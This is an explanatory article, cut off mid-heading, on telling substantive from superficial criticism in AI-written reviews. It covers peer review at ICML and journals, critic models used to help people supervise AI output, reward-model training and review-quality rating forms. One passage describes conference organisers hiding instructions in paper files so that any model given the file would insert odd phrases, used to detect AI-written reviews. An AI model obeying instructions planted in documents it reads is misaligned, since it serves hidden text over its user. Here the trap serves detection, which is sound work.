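# What distinguishes substantive from superficial critique in AI feedback

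## What is AI feedback, and what is a critique for?

AI feedback is an AI model's written evaluation of a piece of work, such as a research paper, a computer program or another model's answer. The model is a language model, which developers train first to predict the next word in very large amounts of text, and then to answer questions and follow instructions. Within minutes, it can read a long manuscript and return several pages of criticism in the tone and format of an expert's report.

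An AI system can easily match the tone and format of a review without telling the reader anything about the work. Researchers who study AI feedback therefore try to distinguish substantive criticism, which is correct, matters to the work and includes enough evidence for a reader to check it, from criticism that only sounds substantive. How much the difference matters depends on who uses the criticism. Authors and editors use it to improve and select papers, people who supervise AI systems use it to decide whether to trust an output, and developers use it to train models.

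An invented case makes the problem concrete. Suppose that researchers test a tutoring app for mathematics. Thirty pupils at one school use the app and thirty at another school do not. In their paper the researchers conclude that the app raised maths scores by 8 points. Section 2 of the paper describes the pupils and gives their ages. Section 3 reports test scores, all of them from after the trial. An AI model reviews the paper and returns four criticisms:

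- A: "More experiments and baselines would strengthen the paper." (A baseline is a simpler or existing method that researchers compare with a new one.)
- B: "The study cannot separate the app's effect from differences between the two schools, and section 3 gives no scores from before the trial."
- C: "Table 2 lists 31 control pupils, but the text gives 30." (The control pupils are the ones who did not use the app.)
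- D: "The pupils' ages are missing."

Each of these is a review item, meaning one criticism of one aspect of a work. All four are short, polite and grammatical, and an editor could find any of them in a real report.

### Reviews for authors and editors

Peer review is the procedure by which journals and conferences ask independent experts to judge a manuscript before they publish it. In its present form it is fairly recent. Gartenberg, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *More Versus Better*, point out that *Nature* made outside review compulsory for all submissions only in 1973, and *The Lancet* in 1976. Reviewers almost always work unpaid. Many are graduate students, postdocs or junior professors, as Verma (2026) notes in *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?*

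In machine learning, conferences do much of the work that journals do elsewhere. Kim, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*, describe the process at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), which received 24,661 papers and accepted 26.6 percent of them. Each paper in the main track drew close to four reviews on average. A reviewer reads the paper, writes comments, scores the paper from 1 to 6 and states from 1 to 5 how confident that score is. An area chair, a researcher who oversees the reviewing of a group of papers, recruits reviewers, watches over the quality of their reports, leads their discussion and writes a meta-review that recommends a decision. More senior chairs discuss the borderline cases and settle the outcome. Authors get a say before that happens: they can answer the reviewers in a response that researchers call a rebuttal,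 one of the stages that Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) set out in *Can AI Be a Good Peer Reviewer?*

At a journal, editors do the area chair's job. Gartenberg and colleagues edit *Organization Science*, a management journal, where a managing editor first screens each manuscript for plagiarism and similar problems. A deputy editor then decides whether it deserves review, and a senior editor closer to the subject either sends it to reviewers or rejects it. The reviewers return written comments and a recommendation, and the editor decides. If a paper is promising but unfinished, the editor invites its authors to revise and resubmit it, and the reviewers' criticisms become their list of work to do. About one in ten first submissions to the journal has received this invitation since late 2022.

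A review serves both the editor, who mainly needs to know whether the central claim holds, and the author, who needs to know what to change. A flaw that no revision can fix may settle the editor's decision but leave the author no option except to run a new study. A list of missing references may help the author a good deal but barely affect the decision.

Peer review is also the best place to find methods for judging criticism, because it leaves a thorough record. Several people assess the same manuscript independently, and their reports and scores survive, often with the author's reply and the revised paper. Researchers can therefore check whether two reviewers noticed the same fault, ask editors how useful they found a report, deliberately put an error into a manuscript and count how many reviewers catch it, or trace a criticism to the change it produced. Some venues publish this material.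 *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (Fichtl, Ellinger and colleagues, 2026) drew on two of them: the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), which posts its reviews and scores online, and *Nature Communications*, which publishes reviewers' reports for many of its papers.

The people who built these methods were mostly studying what was wrong with human reviewing. King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, cite studies going back to 1997 that document low agreement between reviewers, bias, unhelpful comments and failure to detect major errors. This research supplies ways to measure criticism, but because of the faults it documents, we can't assume a point is right just because a human reviewer raised it.

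### How common AI is in reviewing

ICML 2026 gives the most detailed picture because its organisers ran two sets of reviewing rules side by side. One banned language models. The other let reviewers use a model to understand the paper and related work and to polish their own prose, but not to identify the paper's strengths and weaknesses or draft the review. In an anonymous survey afterwards, Kim and colleagues found that 22.5 percent of reviewers under the ban had used a language model anyway, compared with 91.5 percent of reviewers under the looser rules who had used one.

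Other measures at the same conference give very different numbers. The organisers hid instructions in the files of papers under the ban, telling any model given the file to include two odd phrases in its text. This trap flagged about 1.5 percent of roughly 53,000 reviews. Kim and colleagues ran AI-text detection software on a sample, and it classed only 52.2 percent of the reviews of such papers as human-written. These methods measure different things. The trap catches reviewers who upload the file and copy the output without noticing the phrases, the survey catches those willing to admit they used AI, and the detector can flag prose that a model has only tidied.

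Reviewers can also use a model without letting it do the criticising. ICML reviewers most often reported using one to polish text they had written themselves (73.8 percent) and to understand the paper (66.5 percent). Still, 36.5 percent of reviewers under the looser rules, which forbade handing over the judgement, admitted to at least one forbidden use.

The practice extends well beyond one conference. Pangram, which makes the detector, classed 21 percent of the reviews at ICLR 2026 as fully AI-generated. Gartenberg and colleagues used the same software and found some AI writing in over 30 percent of recent reviews at *Organization Science*. Pangram has an interest in finding a lot of AI writing, but the journal's editors do not, and they compared their results with reviews from before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022.

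Conferences and journals have different rules on whether reviewers may use AI. In May 2026, Fichtl and colleagues collected the policies of 63 leading AI conferences and 48 medical journals. Thirteen of the conferences banned reviewers from using AI, 32 allowed limited use, and 17 had no policy. The remaining conference, AAAI, had supplied an AI review for every paper in its main track. Of the medical journals, 28 banned reviewers from using AI. ICLR required reviewers for its 2026 conference to disclose any use of a language model and take responsibility for its output.

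### Critiques that help people supervise AI

The second use of AI feedback is to help people review the work of AI models. These models now write programs and reports faster than people can check them, so someone who has to approve the output can ask another model to look for faults first. A language model trained to find and explain such faults is called a critic model.

The idea depends on mistakes being easier to confirm than to find. Finding a mistake in a thousand lines of code may take a programmer an afternoon, while confirming one that somebody else has found may take a minute. Suppose a model writes a program that averages test scores, and a critic model reports that the program crashes when a class has no pupils. The programmer can check this by running the program on an empty class. Some criticisms are harder to check. If a model had written the tutoring-app paper, its supervisor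 could check C by comparing two numbers, but checking B would take some understanding of how trials work.

If a critic model misses a real fault, this supervisor may approve bad work with more confidence than before. If it reports a fault that does not exist, the supervisor loses time or, worse, "repairs" something that was correct. Authors are better protected against false alarms because they usually know their paper more thoroughly than any reviewer does and can argue back. A supervisor may have less knowledge of the work than the model that produced it, which is often why they want a critic. The evidence given for a criticism therefore matters more to a supervisor than to an author.

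### Critiques and scores that train models

Developers also use evaluations to change how a model behaves. Models need this because, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) explains, a model trained only to predict text just continues whatever text it is given. When Lambert gave one such model the opening words of a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006, it produced George W. Bush's name and then continued with text about executive orders and internet gambling law. Developers first correct this by training the model on examples of good answers. For qualities that are hard to write down as rules, such as helpfulness or tone, they use preference training.

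In preference training, a person compares two answers to the same request and marks the better one. Developers use many such choices to train a reward model, which gives a text a single score predicting how well people would like it. Then, over many rounds of reinforcement learning, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

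The usual reward model follows a formula named after the statisticians Bradley and Terry. If two texts have the scores r₁ and r₂, the predicted chance that a person prefers the first is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(r₂ − r₁)).

When two texts have equal scores, the reward model gives each a 50 percent chance of being chosen. A lead of one point raises the chance to about 73 percent, and a lead of two raises it to about 88 percent. These chances depend only on the gap between the scores, so adding ten points to every score would not change them. In training, the penalty for each comparison is −log P, where P is the chance the model gave to the text the person chose. The penalty is about 0.13 if the chosen text led by two points and about 2.13 if the rejected text did, and the algorithm corrects the scores accordingly.

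The same procedure works for criticisms. An annotator could read A and B from the tutoring-app review and pick one, and the reward model would learn to give higher scores to criticisms like the chosen one. The comparison records which criticism the annotator chose but not why. The formula has no term for whether a criticism is true, so truth affects the score only to the extent that it affected annotators' choices.

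Human comparisons are slow and expensive, so developers often use an AI judge instead, a language model that scores or compares texts. An early large-scale example is Constitutional AI, a method Anthropic uses for its Claude models. Lambert describes it as having two parts. In the first, a model answers a request, criticises its own answer against a written principle and revises it, and developers train the model on the revised answers. These critiques are ordinary prose that a person could read. In the second, a model reads two answers and picks the one that better fits the principles, and developers use these picks in place of human comparisons. The model only has to give its choice for this part, without a written critique.

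Developers can give a judge more guidance by supplying a rubric, a list of criteria for one request. Lambert reproduces a template for science questions that asks for 7 to 20 criteria, weights most of them from 1 to 5 by importance, and gives common pitfalls negative weights. Rubrics are useful for tasks such as reviewing a paper, where a computer cannot simply verify the answer as it can with a sum or a program that has tests.

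Researchers have already used reviews as a training signal. Wu and colleagues describe CycleResearcher, a system in which one model learns to imitate human reviewers' scores, and its scores are used as the reward for training a second model that writes papers. An author can object to a mistaken review, and a supervisor can overrule a critic model, but here a mistaken score directly affects the next update to the writing model, and nobody sees the mistake unless someone inspects the scores. Developers also train reviewing models with reinforcement learning, which affects the kind of criticism those models write.

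## What makes a single criticism substantive?

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) identifies three parts that a criticism can have: a target, a claim and evidence. The target is the part of the work being criticised, such as a figure, an equation or a conclusion. The claim is what the reviewer thinks is wrong or missing. The evidence is whatever supports the claim, such as a quotation, a calculation or an earlier publication. In the paper's example, two reviewers object to Figure 2, one because it has no error bars and the other because of its colour scheme. Their criticisms share a target but make different claims. If both objected to the missing error bars and quoted different sentences in support, only their evidence would differ.

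Criticism B in the tutoring-app review has all three parts. Its target is the conclusion that the app raised scores by 8 points, its claim is that differences between the two schools could explain the gap, and its evidence is that section 3 gives no scores from before the trial. Criticism A, "More experiments and baselines would strengthen the paper", targets the whole paper and gives no evidence.

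### A test in three steps

Kim and colleagues asked 45 scientists to grade 2,960 review items, taken from human and AI reviews of 82 papers in *Nature* and its sister journals. For each item, the scientists answered up to three questions:

1. Is the main point correct and clearly stated? The answer is yes or no, and graders had to choose no if they had the slightest doubt about any part of it.
2. If it is correct, is it significant? "Significant" means that the authors would improve the paper meaningfully by addressing it. "Marginally significant" covers typos, matters of style and other comments worth keeping. "Not significant" means that the review would be better without it.
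3. If it is at least marginally significant, does the reviewer support it with enough evidence or concrete reasoning?

An item counts as "fully positive" if it is correct, gets the top grade for significance and has enough evidence. This is very close to what "substantive" means here.

The order matters because a false criticism can be both alarming and well documented. Suppose a reviewer accuses the tutoring-app researchers of giving the two schools different exams and quotes three passages in support, but has misread them. If graders gave one mark for each quality, this accusation might earn two marks out of three, one for its importance and one for its quotations. Criticism C, which correctly points out that Table 2 lists 31 control pupils and the text 30, would also earn two. Under the three-step test, the accusation fails at the first question, so its quotations don't count.

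Graders judge significance only for criticisms they have already found correct, so a reviewer who writes ten criticisms, six of them false, can still get a perfect score for significance if the four correct ones are significant.

In this test, "not correct" includes criticisms that are false, partly wrong or unclear. One expert also used it for a criticism whose content was fine. Claude Opus 4.5, one of the study's three AI reviewers, disputed a paper's claim to outperform older methods by citing an analysis that appeared two years after the manuscript. The expert marked the criticism as not correct because nobody could have expected the authors to know of that analysis.

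Readers can't always answer the questions in their logical order. These graders specialized in the papers' subfields and could often judge for themselves whether a criticism was right. Someone supervising an AI model's work may lack that knowledge and have to start with the evidence.

Here is how the test applies to the four criticisms of the tutoring-app paper:

| Criticism | Correct? | Significant? | Enough evidence? | Grade |
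|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: more experiments and baselines | Yes, trivially | No | Not asked | Generic |
| B: schools may differ, no earlier scores | Yes | Yes | Yes | Substantive |
| C: 31 control pupils or 30 | Yes | Marginally | Yes | Nitpick |
| D: pupils' ages missing | No | Not asked | Not asked | Specific but false |

A is hard to dispute, since more experiments would strengthen almost any paper. A strict grader might still reject it at the first question because it is unclear which experiments are needed. B matters because the paper's main conclusion depends on it. If the pupils at the app's school were already 8 points ahead, the app may have done nothing. Anyone can check the evidence for B in section 3.

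C might point to something worse than a typing error, such as a pupil the researchers dropped from the analysis. But if the test is marked out of 100, adding or removing one pupil in a group of about 30 changes the average by at most slightly more than 3 points, which can't explain a gap of 8. If the paper had reported a gap of 1 point, the same remark could have been important. D would matter if it were true, because older pupils generally know more maths, but section 2 gives the ages.

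Real review items are less tidy. Kim and colleagues print three about the same paper, two from a human reviewer and one from an AI reviewer. The paper presents a way to simulate moving molecules with fewer computationally intensive quantum calculations. In the first human item, the reviewer says that the comparison in Figure 2 could include Car-Parrinello molecular dynamics, a method commonly used for small distortions of a molecule, and that the authors should at least mention it. In the second, the reviewer asks whether the authors would recommend combining their method with certain more elaborate quantum calculations, which could be an important application. Each item is a few sentences long and relies on the authors' knowledge of the field.

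The AI reviewer's item is much longer. It concerns a step in which the program solves an equation using a table, or matrix, of how much the stored calculations overlap. When two stored calculations are nearly identical, the equation becomes unstable, as division does when the divisor is close to zero. As evidence, the reviewer quotes the manuscript's description of the step, the code that carries it out without a safety check, and a warning in the software library's documentation. It also reports testing an extreme case, which crashed the code.

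This is a lot of evidence, and an author could check all of it. It shows that the program can fail, but not that it failed in any of the paper's simulations. The difference in length is also partly due to the instructions. Kim and colleagues told the AI reviewers to support every claim with quotations and to write five to seven sentences on each one, while the human reviewers wrote in whatever form they liked.

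### The substitution test

A quick way to spot a generic criticism is to check whether it would fit just as well in a review of another paper in the same field. If it would, the authors learn very little from it about their own work. Criticism A would fit a paper on translation software or weather forecasting unchanged, while criticism B would fit only a study that compared two schools and had no scores from before the trial.

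*LLMs Assist NLP Researchers* (Du, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives a real example from natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computer science that deals with human language. An AI reviewer complained that a paper's focus on pretrained models, which developers have already trained on general text, might limit its use in areas without suitable models. The researchers judged that this complaint would apply to most papers in the field.

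An author may not notice that a criticism is generic, because a general statement can feel personal to the person who receives it. In an experiment published in 1949, the American psychologist Bertram Forer gave his students a personality test and then gave each a supposedly individual description based on the results. Every student received the same text, made up of statements that fit most people, such as that they tended to be critical of themselves. On average, they rated its accuracy at more than 4 out of 5. The analogy is limited, because Forer studied descriptions of personality, many of them flattering, and authors have more reason to argue with a review than his students had to argue with a compliment. But an author who reads only the reviews of one paper is in a similar position to the students, who couldn't see that everyone else had the same description.

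The most important limit of the substitution test is that a common flaw can be fatal. If the tutoring-app researchers had tested only pupils who used the app, "There is no control group" would be a devastating criticism, even though reviewers have written that sentence about thousands of other studies. It helps to ask whether the criticism would be true of the other paper, instead of whether the words would fit. "There is no control group" is false of a paper that has one, while "More experiments would strengthen the paper" is true of almost any paper.

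Even this version of the substitution test fails when a flaw is widespread. If nine in ten papers in a field lacked a control group, criticizing that lack would be correct for nearly all of them and serious for each one that claimed to show cause and effect. A criticism that fails the substitution test therefore needs a closer look, using the three-step test to determine whether it is substantive.

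A reviewer can also disguise a generic criticism by adding details from the paper. "More experiments and baselines would strengthen this study of a maths app in two schools" couldn't be used in another review as written, but only because it repeats the paper's topic. Removing the description of the topic before applying the test solves this problem. A criticism can still pass the test and be false. "The pupils' ages are missing" would make no sense in most reviews, but this paper does report the ages.

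### Earlier catalogues of poor comments

Before researchers graded criticisms for their merits, some had compiled lists of their faults. Du and colleagues built a dataset called ReviewCritique from 100 NLP papers that authors had submitted to ICLR and NeurIPS, another large machine-learning conference, between 2020 and 2023. It contains 380 human reviews of these papers, along with 60 reviews of 20 of them by GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5. Experienced NLP researchers read the papers and marked every deficient sentence in the reviews. A sentence was deficient if it did any of the following:

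- got the paper's facts wrong or misinterpreted it;
- offered no constructive feedback;
- passed an overly subjective, emotional or offensive judgement;
- described a weakness without supporting evidence.

They marked 14.0 percent of the models' sentences as deficient, compared with 6.3 percent of the human reviewers' sentences. They sorted the deficient sentences into 23 types, and the most common types differed between the two groups. Human reviewers most often misunderstood the paper (23 percent of their deficient sentences), overlooked something it stated (20 percent) or showed a lack of expertise (18 percent). The models most often asked for experiments or analyses outside the paper's scope (30 percent of their deficient sentences, compared with 4 percent for humans).

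Only 7 percent of the models' deficient sentences revealed a lack of expertise. Du and colleagues attribute this to the models' reviews being superficial and unspecific, and so rarely detailed enough to contain mistakes an expert would notice. Criticism A is also too vague to contain that kind of mistake.

Vague critiques, which complain that something is missing without saying clearly what, make up about 0.6 percent of all the human reviewers' sentences and 1.0 percent of the models'. They are a larger share of the humans' deficient sentences (9.3 percent, against 7.2 percent for the models) because the models had more than twice the rate of deficient sentences. The model figures describe models from 2024 and are weak evidence about current ones. The labels also identify only faults, and a sentence can avoid them all without being worth much. For example, C, the remark about the 31st pupil,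 is accurate, calm, easy to act on and supported by evidence.

In guidelines for ACL Rolling Review, which handles reviewing for the main NLP conferences, Anna Rogers and Isabelle Augenstein listed 14 common ways to dismiss a paper and explained what was wrong with each. "The results are not surprising" is a weak criticism because many findings seem obvious only in retrospect. "The results are not novel" needs references to the earlier work. "This method is too simple" treats a strength as a flaw, since a simple solution is usually easier to use and less likely to break. They also objected to reviewers who doubt that a method tested only on, say, German will work for other languages, because the same doubt applies to work tested only on English.

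Purkayastha, Li and colleagues (2025), in *LazyReview: A Dataset for Uncovering Lazy Thinking in NLP Peer Reviews*, define "lazy thinking" as dismissing or criticising papers based on superficial rules of thumb or preconceptions instead of thorough analysis. They labelled 500 passages from reviews written in 2022, before reviewers widely used language models. The most common type of lazy thinking was requesting extra experiments without proper justification, followed by complaints about novelty and language errors. Most of the passages were a single sentence long.

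Even experienced reviewers found it hard to agree on the labels. Purkayastha and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two people agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. With the original guidelines, two annotators reached only 0.31. They easily recognised passages with nothing wrong, but often disagreed about what kind of lazy thinking a bad passage showed. Fuller definitions raised the figure to 0.38, and worked examples raised it to 0.52 on a new set of passages.

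The guidelines are most useful where they explain when a stock complaint is fair. Asking for an extra experiment is fair if the existing experiments are not enough to support the authors' claim. Otherwise it is a suggestion and belongs in a separate part of the review. "The authors should have done X instead" is fair only if their approach prevents them from answering their question, their framing is misleading, or the question was not worth asking. All these conditions require the reviewer to connect the complaint to what the paper is trying to establish. A reviewer could make criticism A fair by writing that the researchers need scores from before the trial because they cannot otherwise credit the app with the 8 points.

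Purkayastha and colleagues also tested whether pointing out lazy thinking helps. They had two pairs of PhD students rewrite 50 reviews. Both pairs had the papers and the existing guidelines, but only one pair also saw which passages showed lazy thinking. Judges preferred that pair's versions to the original reviews in 85 percent of comparisons, both for giving constructive feedback and for justifying their points. They preferred them to the other pair's versions in 70 percent. The researchers did not separately check whether the criticisms were correct, so it is unclear whether the rewritten reviews were more accurate or only better argued.

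### Qualities that are easy to mistake for substance

Kim and colleagues invited their experts to comment on the criticisms they graded, and many of the comments concern criticisms that had one good quality but lacked another. The cases below are among the examples the researchers chose to illustrate weaknesses of AI reviewers, so they don't show how often such criticisms occur.

Specificity, or how closely a criticism is tied to identifiable content in the work, is probably the easiest quality to mistake for substance. Claude Opus 4.5 reviewed a paper that projected future air pollution in China and objected that the authors had not corrected for a known bias in their climate models, which underestimate fine-particle pollution in heavily polluted regions. The criticism named both the models and the pollutant, and the models do have this bias. But the authors had corrected for it, and the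 expert cited the equation and line numbers for the correction. Similarly, Gemini 3.0 Pro reported that a paper on a powerful new MRI scanner did not describe its imaging methods. The paper did describe them, but without a subheading.

Whether authors can act on a criticism is separate from whether it is substantive. Claude Opus 4.5 pointed out that a study of brain disorders relied on maps of gene activity from healthy people, although the disorders may change that activity. The expert agreed but called the criticism unconstructive because the authors could not realistically fix the problem. According to Kim and colleagues, no equivalent maps of patients exist. The objection is reasonable from the authors' point of view, but an editor still needs to know how far to trust the study's conclusions, and the authors could at least state the limitation. With the correction in C, by contrast, the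 authors would know exactly what to change but would gain almost nothing by changing it.

A long criticism can look thorough even when a shorter one would be enough. The paper on the MRI scanner reported no evidence of harm to its volunteers, and GPT-5.2 objected that a small, short study could not show that the scanner was safe. The point was defensible, but the expert complained that a review of a paper about imaging methods should not open with six paragraphs on biological effects. Kim and colleagues note that the review could have just asked for a softer safety claim and a report of how large an effect the study could have detected.

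Tone is no better a guide. GPT-5.2 criticized a study of bacterial communities for calling a pattern "universal" without showing that it held beyond the system studied. The expert thought specialists would not read "universal" so literally, but agreed that the paper should state the limits of its claim, and called the criticism "harsh, but correct". Rudeness doesn't make a claim false either. If a reviewer wrote "Anyone who has set foot in a school knows that schools differ", the tutoring-app researchers would have good reason to be annoyed, but they would still need to answer the point.

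Severity, or how serious the reviewer says a flaw is, caused the most trouble in these comments. GPT-5.2 criticised a particle-physics paper for not publishing enough detail for outsiders to repeat the analysis. The expert confirmed that the details were missing but dismissed the criticism as irrelevant, because research teams at CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory, normally keep this material internal. That custom may itself be bad for science, but this is a complaint about the whole field and would apply equally well to many other papers from the same laboratory.

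Experts can also be too quick to defend what is normal in their field. Claude Opus 4.5 objected that an ecology paper had used weak statistical models to project losses of up to 89 percent of species. The factors studied explained between 5 and 36 percent of the variation in the data, depending on the model. The expert replied that the AI did not understand how hard ecology is, and that 36 percent is impressive. That may be a fair defence of the best model, but it doesn't answer the objection to projections from a model that explains only about 5 percent.

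Some criticisms are correct and important but come with no evidence. Suppose an experienced statistician reads the tutoring-app paper and writes only "I don't believe this effect", and a larger trial later finds no effect. The statistician was right, but when the authors received the comment, they could not tell it apart from "The results contradict what I would expect", which is on Rogers and Augenstein's list because reviewers may be resisting evidence against their beliefs. An editor who knows the statistician's record might reasonably seek another opinion, but the criticism fails the third step and is not yet substantive. It could become so if the statistician added a sentence explaining, for instance, that similar apps had much smaller effects in larger trials.

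A reviewer can also expose a flaw by asking a question. "How did the two schools compare before the trial?" is neither true nor false, so the first step of the test doesn't strictly apply to it. The test can instead be applied to what the question implies, which is that the paper doesn't give this information and that its conclusion depends on it. Both claims are true, and the question is as substantive as B if it also points the reader to section 3. "How old were the pupils?" implies that the paper leaves out their ages, and fails for the same reason as D.

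## Do ratings of reviews measure substance?

Grading criticisms one at a time is slow. The scientists who did this for Kim and colleagues spent 469 hours. Journals and conferences usually ask an editor, an area chair or an author to rate a whole review on a short form instead. Editors use these ratings to choose and reward reviewers, and researchers use them to test changes to peer review, including the use of AI. Both uses require that more substantive criticism get higher ratings, which depends on which qualities earn a high score on the form and how well people apply it.

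### The Review Quality Instrument

Susan van Rooyen, Nick Black and Fiona Godlee published the Review Quality Instrument (RQI) in 1999, and it is still in use. It has eight items, each with a score from 1 to 5. Kowalczuk, Dudbridge and colleagues (2015), in *Retrospective analysis of the quality of reviewer reports*, reproduce the items with their scales, which come down to this:

| What the rater considers | Score of 1 | Score of 5 |
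|---|---|---|
| Importance of the research question | Not discussed | Discussed extensively |
| Originality of the paper | Not discussed | Discussed extensively, with references |
| Strengths and weaknesses of the method | Not identified | Comprehensive |
| Specific, useful comments on writing, organisation, tables and figures | None | Extensive |
| Constructiveness | Not at all constructive | Very constructive |
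| Evidence from the paper to support comments | No comments supported | All comments supported |
| Authors' interpretation of the results | No comment | Discussed extensively |
| Tone | Abusive | Courteous |

The overall score is the average of the first seven items, without tone.

The items on importance, originality and interpretation reward a reviewer for discussing a topic. Someone reviewing the tutoring-app paper could read only the title, write a page on why school mathematics matters, and earn a 5 for importance. The items on method and presentation are stricter, because a rater can refuse to count a false weakness as "identified" or a pointless comment as "useful". But their top scores are for comprehensive and extensive comments, so a reviewer who lists ten weaknesses will normally score higher than one who explains the weakness that matters.

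The item on evidence comes closest to the three-step test for single criticisms, but it covers only the third step. The false accusation about different exams could get full marks on this item because it includes three quotations. None of the eight items measures whether the reviewer's comments are correct.

Suppose a review of the tutoring-app paper consisted only of criticism B, which points out that the two schools may have differed before the trial. It would get a 1 for importance, originality and presentation. Even with a 5 on each of the other four items, its average would be (3 × 1 + 4 × 5) / 7, or about 3.3. A review that earned a 4 on every item but missed the problem with the schools would score 4.0, although an editor would learn more from B. A broad review can have little substance, but the RQI's breadth is still worth having, because editors need an opinion on whether a paper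 is important and original, and a reviewer who ignores most of the paper has done only part of the job.

Kowalczuk and colleagues used the RQI to score 800 reports from three biology and medical journals. For two of the journals, they chose manuscripts that had one reviewer suggested by the authors and one found by someone else. Both kinds of reviewer got similar RQI scores, but the author-suggested reviewers were significantly more favourable. About two-thirds of them recommended acceptance and only 2 to 5 percent recommended rejection. For 30 manuscripts that the journals eventually rejected, the author-suggested reviewer had favoured acceptance or revision while the other had recommended rejection. The two reviewers can hardly both have been right, but the RQI scores can't be used to tell which group was wrong more often.

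Two senior members of the publisher's staff rated every report separately, and their agreement was only moderate. Weighted Cohen's kappa, which penalises large gaps between scores more than small ones, was generally around 0.4. Before rating the third journal's reports, they discussed what each score should mean. Agreement then improved on six of the eight items but was still moderate.

The choice of rater affected one of the study's main results. Reports at a journal where reviewers sign their names scored 5 percent higher overall than reports at a similar journal where reviewers stay anonymous. The difference was statistically significant in one rater's scores, but in the other's it could easily have been due to chance.

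### Other rating forms

Medical journals have used many other forms. Superchi, González and colleagues (*Tools used to assess the quality of peer review reports*, 2019) searched for all those described in English up to October 2017 and found 24, the oldest from 1985. None came with a definition of review quality, and only one, an earlier version of the RQI, came with a description of how it was developed. Three had reports of validation (whether the form measures what it is supposed to), and nine had reports of reliability (whether repeated ratings, or ratings by different people, give similar results). Researchers had nevertheless used five of the forms to measure outcomes in randomised trials of peer review.

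The instructions for 16 of the 24 forms did not define the scores. One form had just four grades, labelled poor, fair, good and excellent. Another defined its lowest grade partly by lateness and failure to follow the journal's preferred format. Of the 18 forms with more than one item, 11 covered how detailed or thorough the comments were, but only one covered comments on statistical methods.

More detailed instructions can also work against substantive criticism. On one five-point scale that Superchi and colleagues reproduce, a rater can give the lowest grade for "faulty reasoning", which penalises some incorrect criticism, but also when the reviewer totally disagrees with the other reviewers and the editor. If three reviewers praised the tutoring-app paper and a fourth explained why its conclusion did not follow, an editor who took this literally could give the fourth the lowest grade.

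Superchi, Hren and colleagues then built their own form, ARCADIA, which they describe in *Development of ARCADIA* (2020). They collected 132 items from the existing forms and removed duplicates, which left 17. They dropped two of these and added five, for a total of 20. Between November 2018 and February 2019, 198 editors and 248 authors in biomedicine rated the importance of each item. The survey also included a definition of review quality, which 84 percent of those who answered accepted. Under the final version of the definition, a review is good to the extent that it helps editors make an informed and unbiased decision and, secondarily, helps authors improve the manuscript.

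Editors and authors gave the highest rating to whether the reviewer understands the manuscript correctly. Comments on the soundness of the methods came second and fairness third. The bottom three were comments on originality, presentation and whether the manuscript follows reporting guidelines. The RQI, by contrast, gives originality and presentation the same weight as method. These opinions come from a small, self-selected group, since fewer than 8 percent of the people invited by email completed the survey.

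Half of the 20 candidate items still only recorded whether the reviewer "comments on" a topic. After the survey, a committee of five revised the list into a checklist of 14 items, which a rater marks yes, no or not applicable. The items cover the study's importance, its methods, the interpretation of its results, the transparency of its reporting and the character of the reviewer's comments. Editors and authors later tried the checklist on reviews from *The BMJ* and *BMJ Open*. Superchi concluded in her doctoral thesis, *Measuring Review Report Quality in Health Research* (2020), that the checklist's measurement properties were "not entirely satisfactory" and recommended a new version.

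The ARCADIA definition is sensible but hard to apply, because a rater can't tell whether a review helped without knowing whether its criticisms were right. An editor who rejects a paper because of a false criticism has not made an informed decision, however helpful the review seemed.

### The ICML 2026 scale

At ICML 2026, area chairs gave each review a single overall grade from 0 to 6. Kim and colleagues reproduce the scale, which describes each level, in their study of the conference. A 0 is for "a generic review applicable to any paper", a short and dismissive review, or one that appears to come entirely from a language model. A 3 is for an acceptable review in which nothing stands out. A 6 is for an excellent review that helps the authors improve the paper in a non-trivial way or contributes a unique piece of information crucial for the decision.

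This scale comes much closer to measuring substance than the RQI does. Its lowest grade is in effect the substitution test applied to a whole review. A review containing only criticism B could get a 6, because one crucial piece of information is enough for that grade. The scale doesn't explicitly assess correctness, although an area chair could count false criticisms among the "serious flaws" that lower a grade.

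The lowest grade also covers several faults that can occur separately. A review can read as if a model wrote it and still be correct and specific. An area chair grading such a review has to choose between a 0 for its apparent origin and a higher grade for its content. A researcher who later sees a 0 can't tell which fault led to it.

Area chairs also have little time to check what reviewers write. ICML 2026 had 1,728 area chairs and more than 90,000 reviews in its main track, or roughly 50 reviews per chair.

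### AI reviews rated on the RQI

In *Quality and Comprehensiveness of Peer Reviews of Journal Submissions*, Alahdab, Franco and colleagues used the RQI to compare AI and human reviews. They had five models review submissions to *The BMJ*: GPT-4o, o3, Claude 3.5, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Their preliminary results cover five submissions, with 25 AI reviews and 10 human ones. One experienced editor rated all 35 reviews.

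The AI reviews scored significantly higher than the human reviews on three of the eight items. They averaged 4.12 versus 2.70 for identifying strengths and weaknesses, 4.00 versus 3.00 for constructiveness, and 3.72 versus 1.80 for comments on writing, tables and figures.

With so few reviews, small differences on the other items could easily have gone unnoticed, but these gaps are too large to dismiss as luck. If each review counts as an independent observation, the reported averages and spreads give a 95 percent confidence interval of about 0.7 to 2.1 points for the gap on strengths and weaknesses. But the reviews are not really independent, because they cover only five papers and one editor scored them all. If that editor happened to like long, orderly lists of weaknesses, every AI review would have scored higher. The study is therefore good evidence that this editor preferred the models'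 reviews of these papers on these items, but much weaker evidence about other editors and papers.

The RQI also gives its top scores for strengths and weaknesses and for presentation to comprehensive and extensive comments, which a language model can produce in seconds. The ratings don't measure how many of the weaknesses were real. Alahdab and colleagues planned to extend the comparison to 200 submissions at four BMJ journals, with a second editor's ratings and a survey of authors. More raters and papers would address the reliance on one editor's taste, but the RQI would still have no item for correctness. The models also date from 2024 and early 2025, so the results are weak evidence about current ones.

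### Padding a review raises its rating

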